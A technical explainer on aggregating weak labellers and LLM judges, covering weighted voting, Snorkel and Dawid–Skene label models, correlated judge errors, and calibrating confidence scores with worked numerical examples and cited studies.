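Suppose three labellers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. The most accurate labeller votes yes and the other two vote no. The odds of "yes" are 9 × (3/7)² = 1.65, so "yes" has a probability of 1.65/2.65 = 0.62, even though it lost the majority vote. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote. The best labeller has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20 and the others have ln(7/3) = 0.85 each, so the yes vote outweighs the two no votes by 2.20 to 1.70. A labeller that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

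In this example the weighted label always matches the best labeller's vote, so it is right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the majority vote. The other two labellers affect only the confidence, which is 0.98 when all three agree and 0.62 when both disagree with the best one.

The company's labellers have different error rates for supported and unsupported answers, so it needs the full ratios from the table. For the warranty answer, the odds of "not supported" start at 21/279, or 0.075. The numbers function votes "supported" on 8 of the 21 unsupported answers and 200 of the 279 supported ones, so its ratio is (8/21)/(200/279), or 0.53. The ratios for shared words, the exclusion term and the judge are 0.60, 31 and 5.5. The quotation function abstained, which the company treats as no evidence either way. Multiplying the starting odds by the four ratios gives odds of about 4.1, or a probability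 of 0.80, which is the confidence the label model gave this answer.

The result is sensitive to small counts. If the exclusion function had flagged 12 supported answers instead of 6, its ratio would have been 15.5 and the confidence 0.67.

In *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems*, Vasudevan (2025) used this method at LinkedIn to combine ten labelling functions that detect irrelevant job-search results. The system estimated the ratios from 80% of a set of 4,500 human labels. On the other 20%, the combined score ranked an irrelevant result above a relevant one 86% of the time. Vasudevan calculates that about 400 labels are enough to measure how often a function votes a certain way to within 5 percentage points. But the ratios require measuring that rate separately for each true label. To find 400 unsupported answers, the company would have to label about 5,700 random ones.

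### Recovering accuracies from agreement

The company needs the 300 human-labelled answers to test the label model's confidence, which is another reason not to use them to set the model's weights. It can instead estimate the weights from all 10,000 answers without using human labels.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a simple method. Code each vote and each unknown true label *y* as +1 or −1. The product *v*ⱼ*y* is +1 when labeller *j* is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is 2*a*ⱼ − 1. Since *y*² is always 1, multiplying two labellers' votes gives *v*₁*v*₂ = (*v*₁*y*)(*v*₂*y*). If their errors are independent and each labeller is equally accurate on both labels, the average of this product is

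$$E_{12} = (2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

The left side requires no true labels, because it is the share of outputs on which the two labellers agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three labellers give three such equations, and solving them gives

$$2a_1-1 = \sqrt{\frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}}$$

Suppose labeller 1 agrees with each of the others on 66% of the outputs, and labellers 2 and 3 agree with each other on 58%. Then *E*₁₂ and *E*₁₃ are 0.32 and *E*₂₃ is 0.16. The formula gives 2*a*₁ − 1 = √(0.32 × 0.32/0.16) = 0.8, so *a*₁ is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.4 for labellers 2 and 3, so each has an accuracy of 0.7.

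Accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement, so we have to assume that the labellers are mostly better than chance. With more than three labellers, Fu and colleagues apply the formula to every suitable group of three and take the mean or median of the results. On relatively simple problems, their software estimated the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods.

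The estimates need many outputs. With 10,000, sampling error in *E*₂₃ alone can move the estimate of labeller 1's accuracy between about 0.88 and 0.93. With 300, *E*₂₃ could plausibly range from 0.05 to 0.27, and the low end would imply an accuracy above 1.

A worse problem arises when one label is more common than the other. If three programs each vote "supported" on a random 93% of the answers, any two of them agree 87% of the time. The formula then gives each program an accuracy of 0.93, although its votes have nothing to do with the answers. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a 2015 method that avoids this by subtracting each labeller's average vote before multiplying. The random programs then show no more agreement than expected by chance. The method also uses products of three labellers' votes to estimate how common each true label is, and then calculates each labeller's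 accuracy on each label separately.

All of this assumes that labellers make independent errors, but language models often make correlated ones. When Lee and colleagues applied the 2015 method to real judges and reward models, it did worse than a plain average of their scores in 7 of 10 settings.

### Dawid–Skene estimation

Dawid and Skene's older method, now a standard baseline for combining LLM judges, estimates a whole table for each labeller instead of one accuracy. The entry *C*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) is the probability that labeller *j* votes *l* when the true label is *k*. The table can therefore describe a judge that rarely misses an unsupported answer but often flags supported ones. The method alternates between guessing the labels and estimating the tables:

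1. Give each output starting probabilities for its true label, usually the share of votes for each label.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were fractional true labels. Estimate *π*(*k*), the frequency of label *k*, as its average probability over all outputs. Estimate *C*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) by adding up the probabilities of *k* over the outputs on which labeller *j* voted *l*, and dividing by the sum over all outputs on which *j* voted.
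3. Recalculate each output's probabilities from the new estimates, using the weighted vote described above:

$$P(y_i=k\mid \text{votes}) = \frac{\pi(k)\prod_j C_j(k,v_{ij})}{\sum_m \pi(m)\prod_j C_j(m,v_{ij})}$$

4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

For the three labellers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the procedure starts from the majority label. They match it on 87%, 79% and 79% of outputs, so the first estimates are too low for the best labeller and too high for the other two. Under these estimates, when the best labeller votes yes and the others vote no, "yes" has a probability of only 0.32. The next round gives estimates of 0.85, 0.74 and 0.74. As the two weaker labellers lose weight, the probability of "yes" rises, passing one half within seven rounds. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and here the estimates take a few dozen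 rounds to settle at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70.

In a small dataset, a labeller may never have voted "supported" on an answer that seemed unsupported. Its table would then contain a zero, and a single "supported" vote from it would overrule every other labeller. Developers avoid this by adding a small number to each count; *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) adds 0.5. With a small dataset, they can also start from human labels instead of votes. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did so with 400 human labels and two LLM classifiers. Agreement between only two labellers isn't enough to determine the accuracy of each, so the results must depend heavily on those human labels and on the numbers added to the counts.

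Each judge's table also grows quickly with the number of possible labels, reaching 20 free numbers on a five-point scale. *AGORA* (2026) finds that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many outputs as a model designed for graded scores to reach the same accuracy. Dawid–Skene also doesn't account for some outputs being harder to label than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative, GLAD, which gives each output a difficulty score and each labeller a single ability score, but can't represent a judge that errs mostly in one direction.

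### What Snorkel's label model adds

Ratner and colleagues designed Snorkel's label model for labelling functions, which often abstain and often resemble one another. For each output, the model adds one weight for each function that votes, a second for each function whose vote matches the true label, and a third for each pair of functions marked as related that give the same result. The probability of a combination of votes and true label is proportional to the exponential of this sum. Training chooses the weights that make the observed votes most probable, without using the true labels. A function's second weight is ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), as in the weighted vote, and the third keeps a rule and its near-copies from counting as separate evidence.

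This version of the model assumes that an abstention carries no information about the true label, which is wrong for some functions. The company's exclusion function, for example, abstains on 7 of the 21 unsupported answers and 273 of the 279 supported ones, so an abstention lowers the odds that the answer is unsupported to about a third of what they were. Vasudevan's version keeps this information by giving abstentions their own weight.

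Estimating weights is not always worthwhile. On five tasks, Snorkel's label model beat an unweighted majority vote by between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points. The gains are largest when outputs get a moderate number of votes. If most outputs get only one vote, there are few conflicts to resolve. If every output gets a great many votes from labellers that are better than chance on average, the majority is nearly always right without weighting.

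### An early test on preference data

Hauptvogel and colleagues used Snorkel in October 2024 to label preference pairs with surface rules. They used Anthropic's human preferences (HH-RLHF), MT-Bench and two versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated the answers. The second version has overall ratings recalculated to remove inconsistencies. The table gives the nine rules for HH-RLHF and the accuracy of six of them on that version of UltraFeedback.

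| Rule prefers the answer with | Coverage, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, UltraFeedback rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 89% | 52% | 67% |
| Lower reading ease | 75% | 53% | 58% |
| Less varied vocabulary | 51% | 54% | 64% |
| More positive tone | 84% | 52% | 56% |
| More numbers | 7% | 53% | 72% |
| More phrases typical of preferred answers | 28% | 54% | 61% |
| Fewer offensive words | 1% | 60% | – |
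| Fewer harmful words | 4% | 58% | – |
| Fewer obscene words | 2% | 57% | – |

The researchers dropped the last three rules for UltraFeedback because GPT-4's preferred answers contained slightly more of these words, a pattern they didn't expect to hold on new data.

On the pairs whose original labels had been removed, the label model was right 53% of the time for HH-RLHF, 57% for the original UltraFeedback and 64% for the rescored version. None of the rules checks whether an answer is true. For a question asking what year Nebraska joined the union, the label model ranked the answer "What year?" above "1867".

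Combining the rules also gained nothing over using the best single one. On the training part of the rescored UltraFeedback, the label model was right on 66.0% of pairs. Using the length rule alone, and tossing a coin for the 5% of pairs on which it abstains, would give 66.6%. On MT-Bench, the label model scored 67.8% and the same length rule with coin tosses would give 69.0%. A team should compare its label model with its best single rule on its reference set before relying on the model.

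The model's confidence was too high as well. For the rescored UltraFeedback, 27,470 of the 51,531 weak labels had a confidence of at least 0.95. If the confidence values had been accurate, at least 74% of all the labels would have been correct. Several of the rules partly measure length, which may explain some of the overconfidence.

The next table shows the results for reward models trained on the original labels plus weak ones. The "best" column gives the best result among several amounts of weak data, with the most confident labels added first.

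| Dataset | Original labels | F1 without weak labels | Best F1 with weak labels (number added) | F1 with all weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 (956) | 52.1 |
| | 7,236 | 56.1 | 56.0 (988) | 51.6 |
| | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 (2,432) | 52.2 |
| | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 51.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 58.3 |
| | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 (1,890) | 58.6 |
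| | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | 58.8 |
| UltraFeedback rescored | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 (692) | 65.6 |
| | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 (323) | 65.3 |
| | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 (453) | 64.5 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 (16,622) | 76.0 |

On HH-RLHF, weak labels always made the reward model worse once there were 7,236 original labels. Adding all the weak labels made the reward model worse in 9 of the 11 settings. The reported gains are also somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the best amount of weak data using the same evaluation set on which they report results.

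MT-Bench is the exception, but the evidence for it is weak. The weak labels there were for new answers from two small models, so nobody knows how many were correct. The evaluation set had 386 items, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The scores also fluctuated, from 77.3 with 1,902 weak labels to 72.0 with 2,416 and 71.7 with 4,372. With all 13 amounts of weak data, the reward model scored higher than the one trained without any, which suggests a real gain, but all 13 comparisons use that same baseline, whose score may have been low by chance.

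### What has replaced surface rules

Most recent work keeps the statistics and replaces the rules with models that can assess content. *CARE* (2026) describes each judge, or each prompt for a judge, as a labelling function in Snorkel's sense. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) labels preference pairs with two existing models, one better aligned with human preferences than the other. An answer's score is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability the better-aligned model assigns to the answer divided by the probability the other model assigns to it. The answer with the higher score wins. With a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the method scored 82.6 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs checked by people. When the two models were about equally well aligned, the labels were close to random.

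Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied weak supervision to their 33 judges and reward models. Their system, Weaver, turns each score into a yes or no, drops the least useful labellers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from pairwise agreement. It uses true labels for about 1% of the data, mainly to estimate how often answers are correct. With true labels for every answer, weighting beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. With 1% of the labels, weights learned directly from them were about 20% less accurate on average, which is the reason to estimate weights from agreement instead.

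Lee and colleagues' FUSE uses no true labels. It sets the cut-off for each labeller's scores so that the votes come as close as possible to a pattern that independent labellers would produce. In their tests, each method chose one of 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written to each question. On average across five benchmarks, the chosen answer was correct 77.9% of the time with a plain average of the scores, 81.8% with Weaver and 81.9% with FUSE.

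The gain from weighting depends on the labellers. On olympiad mathematics problems, where nine judges were about equally good and made nearly independent errors, FUSE and the plain average both reached 63.8%. On a set of very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, picking an answer at random was right 52.1% of the time, while the plain average reached 51.4% and FUSE 54.3%. The best single judge reached only 53.5%, so any weighting could add little accuracy.

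## When automatic labellers make the same mistakes

The weighted vote, which assumes independent errors, gave "yes" a probability of 0.62 when a labeller with an accuracy of 0.9 voted yes and two with accuracies of 0.7 voted no. If the two weaker labellers are copies, such as one model that a team runs under two names, the second "no" adds no evidence, but the vote still counts it. The correct odds of "yes" are 9 × 3/7 = 3.86, which is a probability of 0.79. With four copies voting no, the vote would give "yes" a probability of 0.23 and choose "no", even though "yes" is still more likely.

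Real labellers rarely make exactly the same mistakes, but partial overlap can matter too. For the warranty answer, the label model's confidence of 0.80 in "not supported" is calculated as if every vote were separate evidence. If the shared-words function adds nothing to the numbers function, the company should leave it out, which raises the confidence to 0.87. But the LLM judge may have reacted to the same exclusion term that the exclusion function found. If the judge's vote adds nothing to that function's vote, leaving out the judge lowers the confidence to 0.42 and flips the label. The company can't choose between these corrections until it knows which labellers make the same mistakes.

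### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared mistake

Recovering accuracies from agreement fails badly when two of the labellers are copies of each other. The best labeller still agrees with each copy on 66% of the outputs, but the copies agree with each other on every output. *E*₁₂ and *E*₁₃ stay at 0.32, while *E*₂₃ rises from 0.16 to 1. The formula then gives the best labeller an accuracy of 0.66 and each copy an accuracy of 1. A label model with these estimates would follow the copies every time, with complete confidence, and be right 70% of the time.

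Labelling more outputs would not expose the error, because the three labellers would produce the same combinations of votes in the same proportions if the copies were always right and the other labeller had an accuracy of 0.66. The votes alone can't show whether labellers agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. To find out, a team needs human labels or an assumption about the labellers.

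*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes shared mistakes among models that judge texts in Indic languages. Models with similar training can agree closely while all missing something that people care about, and averaging their scores then reinforces their shared bias.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real judges are from independence. The panel had nine models from seven families: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, it decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, it chose the more likely of two explanations. Every item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if its label differed from the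 majority label.

For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ (phi), the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. On MNLI, the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this average into an effective number of votes for *k* judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

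Averaging *k* independent votes divides their variance by *k*. When errors are correlated, averaging divides it only by *n*ₑff, the effective number of independent votes, so these nine judges reduce variance about as much as two independent judges would. Five judges already gave an *n*ₑff of 1.96, and adding more with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

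The table also includes a test on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. The last column comes from simulated judges that make the same kinds of error as the real ones, but independently of one another.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
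| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset. But Kohli used the correct labels to identify it, and a team without them wouldn't know which judge to trust.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, nearly all 319 labels would have been correct. On the other 681 items, the majority label was correct 63.1% of the time.

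A model from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) fits these results well. Each output has its own probability *q* that a judge labels it correctly, and *q* varies around the judges' average accuracy *p*:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. When it is high, *q* is close to 0 or 1 for many outputs, so the judges tend to either all be right or all be wrong. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI. With that accuracy and a correlation of 0.391, the model predicts that all nine are right on 28.8% of items (29.0% in Kohli's data), all nine are wrong on 4.7% (5.1%), and at least five are right on 71% (72.0%).

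Some of the shared "mistakes" may be answers to ambiguous questions. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and this third contains 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong. Even groups of ten people, simulated from the human labels, had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared mistakes. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had the fewest on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from a majority vote.

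All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and language inference uses short texts with a fixed set of labels, so the exact figures may not apply to current models or long outputs. But two later studies of other tasks found similar numbers. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked models to predict which of two versions of a product would do better in a trial with real users, and estimated that 16 votes amounted to 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, measured an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, or about 2.6 effective votes. Most of the 21 judges therefore added very little. The panel still beat every one of its members, so a panel with few effective votes can be useful.

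### Choosing judges that differ

Evidence is mixed on whether combining models from different developers reduces shared mistakes. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so changing the model family helped more than changing the prompt. In Kohli's study, the difference was much smaller, at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The correlation was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.16 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

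Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't help either, as it raised the average correlation between them to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Teams should therefore measure this correlation instead of inferring it from who made the judges.

Weighting the labellers' votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene estimation reached 70.7%, slightly worse than an unweighted majority vote, and weights based on the correct labels reached 72.2%. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A method that also used the measured correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

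### Methods that model dependence

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, report larger gains. They add a correction to the weighted vote for each pair of judges:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})} = b + \sum_j a_j v_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk}\, v_j v_k$$

Here *v*ⱼ is 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 otherwise, *a*ⱼ is the judge's weight, and *b*ⱼₖ applies when judges *j* and *k* both vote yes. If the two judges are copies of each other, a negative *b*ⱼₖ can cancel the second vote. If the judges depend on each other in the same way whatever the true label is, the pair terms disappear and the result is again a weighted vote, with a different intercept and with weights that account for the dependence.

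In an invented example, three judges return a combination of votes for which the independent model gives "yes" a probability of 0.968, although the correct probability is 0.038. The example is extreme, because two of the three judges are usually wrong and the combination of votes occurs on only about 1 output in 400.

The tests on real data are more informative. Compared with a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent, the method with six judges raised accuracy from 82% to 90% at recognising relevant passages, from 72% to 79% at detecting toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at recognising faulty summaries. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not compare the method with the best single judge, which beat most of Kohli's panels. The method needs no human labels, but with six judges it must estimate 43 numbers from the votes, and these tests used between 1,000 and 3,000 items.

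*CARE* assumes instead that a few hidden factors influence many judges at once. One factor is quality, and the others are distractions such as length. The method separates these shared factors from links between particular judges, and one version takes the strongest shared factor to be quality. In a set of peer reviews, one of the remaining factors had a correlation of about 0.49 with review length, which suggests that the method had found a real bias.

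*CARE* had the lowest error on all six datasets of scores. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8%, relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback. Relative to a plain average on the same dataset, the reduction was about 9%. It also had the highest accuracy on five of six classification and preference datasets, but only if one picks the better of its two versions for each dataset. On the preference dataset SHP, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for a plain average. The judges were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

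*AGORA* tested the method on three other datasets, each at two sizes. The correlation between the method's scores and human ratings ranged from 0.014 lower to 0.016 higher than the correlation for a plain average.

*AGORA* itself did better than the average in all six comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.027. But it assumes that judges' ratings are independent once the quality of the output is known. It gains accuracy by weighting judges and using the links between dimensions such as coherence and relevance. In the tests where two judges came from the same family, it still beat the average in 96% of panels.

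None of these methods can remove a bias that every judge shares. If all the judges favour long answers, and length affects their scores more than quality does, the strongest common factor is length. *CARE* recommends using a small set of human-rated outputs where this might happen. *AGORA* warns that its results inherit any bias that all the judges share. A pair correction can't remove the bias either, because it accounts for which judges vote together but not whether those votes are right.

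### Calibrating the whole panel or picking its best members

A team with a few hundred human labels could use them to pick its best judges, or it could keep every judge and use the labels to correct the panel's confidence. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on four benchmarks of preference pairs, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. The study used half of the pairs to choose and calibrate judges and the other half for testing.

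Before calibration, using only the best judges was clearly better than using all of them. On JudgeBench, the five most accurate judges together reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for all 38. Li then calibrated both panels the same way and compared their log loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the panel gave to the correct label. The full panel had the lower loss on all four benchmarks, for example 0.016 against 0.019 on JudgeBench and 0.006 against 0.013 on RewardBench 2.

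However, the calibrated results look too good. On JudgeBench, calibration raised the full panel's accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, although it only passes one combined score through a smooth curve. The same step raised a simple majority vote from 70% to 100%. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the pairs were recorded with the same correct answer, so the curve could learn to give that answer every time. In that case, we could learn almost nothing about the judges from a low loss. Li's finding that the calibration method needs only about 30 labels is doubtful for the same reason.

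If a team knew exactly how each combination of votes relates to the true label, keeping every judge could never make its predictions worse, because it could ignore any vote that didn't help. But a team with 300 labels doesn't know this, and calibrating a single combined score can't make up for it. In the earlier example, when the best labeller votes yes and the four copies vote no, the weighted vote gives "yes" a probability of 0.23 when it should be 0.79. When all five votes are reversed, it gives 0.77 when it should be 0.21. Ordinary calibration can move both scores closer to 0.5, but it can't reverse their order.

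Picking the best judge also takes many labels. Suppose that on a quarter of the company's answers, one of two judges is right and the other is wrong. With 300 labels, the difference between their accuracies has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. In Kohli's study, the best judge beat the panel by more than that only on SNLI.

The company should therefore first remove judges that are near-copies of others, which it can find by comparing votes, without human labels. It should also drop judges that often fail to return a usable label. Li suggests a cutoff of about 30% of items, and also suggests dropping judges whose accuracy is more than two standard errors below one half. After that, 300 labels may be enough to compare the remaining panel with one or two strong single judges, but not to rank dozens of judges.

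### Checking for shared errors

With four or more labellers, a team can first look for shared errors using only the votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking for correlation that remains after the label model has estimated the true labels. If two labellers agree much more often than the model predicts, they probably share errors. With only three labellers, two of which are copies, this check can miss the problem entirely because the model's wrong estimates for the copies fit the votes perfectly.

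The reference set allows a direct test. Suppose the company tries a second LLM judge on the 300 calibration answers. The first judge is wrong on 42 of them, the second is wrong on 36, and both are wrong on 24. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5. The correlation is

$$\varphi = \frac{300\times 24 - 42\times 36}{\sqrt{42\times 258\times 36\times 264}} = 0.56$$

so the two judges together are worth about 1.3 votes. Kohli's estimates became stable at 200 to 300 items, so the company has just about enough labels for this. It should also repeat the calculation separately for supported and unsupported answers, because the weighted vote assumes independence within each group. With only 21 unsupported answers, the second result will be very rough.

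Kohli recommends caution when the effective votes are less than half the number of judges. That rule depends too much on panel size. Two judges always pass, even if they are identical, but nine fail once their average correlation exceeds 0.125. The correlation itself is a better guide. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* proposes comparing the judges' kappa with one another to their kappa with the truth. If the first is much higher, the judges probably share mistakes.

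The company should also count the errors among unanimous answers. Suppose all the labellers that vote agree on 180 of the 300 answers, and the label model gives these labels an average confidence of 0.99. At that confidence, about 2 of the labels should be wrong. If people find 9 errors, the confidence is too high on the labels that the company would accept without a human check. Reading the 9 answers may reveal a common cause. If most of them borrow the manual's wording, the company needs a labeller that doesn't rely on wording, since another judge with the same weakness would hardly help.

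## Measuring and correcting a labeller's confidence

Labels with a confidence of 0.98 may be right less than 98% of the time, partly because of shared mistakes and partly because a single judge's confidence can be wrong. Developers rarely publish measurements of a model's confidence. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed technical reports for nine recent model families and found none that reported how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The company therefore has to measure this itself, on its 300 calibration answers, before it accepts any label based on its score.

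### Where a confidence score comes from

| Signal | How a team obtains it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability that the judge gave to the word of its verdict | No extra text, but the provider must release the probabilities |
| Stated probability | Ask the judge how likely its verdict is to be right | A few extra words of output |
| Agreement over repeated samples | Run the judge several times with some randomness and take the share of runs that give the most common verdict | Often ten times as many judge calls |
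| Agreement under changed prompts | Swap the two answers in a pair, or reword the question, and see whether the verdict stays the same | One extra call per change |
| Label model's probability | Combine the votes of several labellers | Running every labeller |
| Reward model's margin | Subtract one answer's score from the other's | Two scores per pair |
| Probe | Train a small model to predict, from the judge's internal activations, whether its verdict is right | Access to the judge's internals and perhaps thousands of labelled verdicts, then very little per output |

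A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the judge gives 0.72 to "supported" and 0.08 to "unsupported", with the rest spread over other tokens, its confidence in "supported" is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Many providers don't release these probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, used 19 language models through their providers' interfaces and got usable token probabilities from none of them.

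Asking for a stated probability works with any model, but models tend to repeat the same few numbers. If token probabilities are available, a team can get a finer score from them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over the ten digits that could follow once the model has written "0.", weighting each by its probability. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91.

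Repeated samples measure how stable a verdict is, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. If the judge misses the warranty exclusion in all ten runs, the agreement is still 1.0. Swapping the order of a pair has only two possible results, the same winner or a different one, but the team can still turn the result into a probability by checking how often the consistent verdicts in its reference set are right.

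The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between a reward model's scores for two outputs into a probability, but that probability is calibrated only if the scores are scaled correctly. *WildReward* (2026) fits the scale on half of a labelled dataset and tests it on the other half. Calibration varies widely between reward models. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on RewardBench was 27 percentage points for the baseline and 5 for the best model.

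In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used a probe on the judge's activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The probe is a linear formula applied to the activations from a middle layer at the last token. They trained it on 4,000 labelled verdicts to predict 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Once trained, it needs only one run of the judge per output.

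### Calibration and ranking quality

A score is calibrated if, among labels with a confidence of *p*, the share that is right is also *p*. Suppose the company's judge, which is right on 258 of the 300 calibration answers, states one of three probabilities each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 200 | 186 | 93% | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.10 |
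| 0.70 | 40 | 27 | 67.5% | 0.025 |
| All | 300 | 258 | 86% | – |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big| = \frac{200}{300}(0.05)+\frac{60}{300}(0.10)+\frac{40}{300}(0.025) \approx 0.057$$

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, acc is the share that are right and conf is their average confidence. Real scores usually take many values, so teams first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The result depends on the choice of bins and on chance. Even a perfectly calibrated judge with these scores would have an ECE of about 0.02 in a typical sample of 300. The overconfidence at 0.98 is too large to be chance, because the 95% interval around the 93% accuracy runs from about 89% to 96%. The gap at 0.85, where there are only 60 answers, is just within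 what chance could explain.

A confidence score should also rank right labels above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The company's judge has an AUROC of 0.70. The margin of error is about 0.08 because there are only 42 wrong labels.

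A confidence score can have a good ECE and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If the judge gave every label a confidence of 0.86, its ECE would be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the company couldn't tell which labels to check. If it halved all its scores, the AUROC would stay at 0.70 but the ECE would rise to 0.40. A score can also be useful without being a probability. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026), GPT-5 judged which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people on 81% of 100 items, and on 92.8% of the items where its confidence was 5.

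The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The company's judge scores 0.114, and the constant confidence of 0.86 scores 0.120. The judge does better despite its worse ECE because its confidence scores carry some information about individual answers.

All these figures pool the two verdicts, which hides the judge's overconfidence in one of them. The judge was right on 98% of its "supported" verdicts but, as its vote counts showed, on only 29% of its "not supported" ones. It never stated a confidence below 0.70, so its confidence in "not supported" was at least 40 percentage points too high on average. A team should therefore measure calibration separately for each label, especially when one label is rare.

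### Three ways to correct the scores

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both start from the log-odds of a score *s*, logit(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and turn the adjusted log-odds back into a probability with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ):

$$\text{temperature: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{Platt: } \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b\big)$$

Temperature scaling uses a single constant, *T*. A value above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes scores away from it. The team chooses the *T* that gives the human labels the highest probability. For the company's 300 answers, *T* is 1.5, which changes 0.98 to 0.93, 0.85 to 0.76 and 0.70 to 0.64. The ECE falls from 0.057 to less than 0.01. For a fair estimate of the corrected ECE, the company should fit *T* on part of the 300 answers and test it on the rest.

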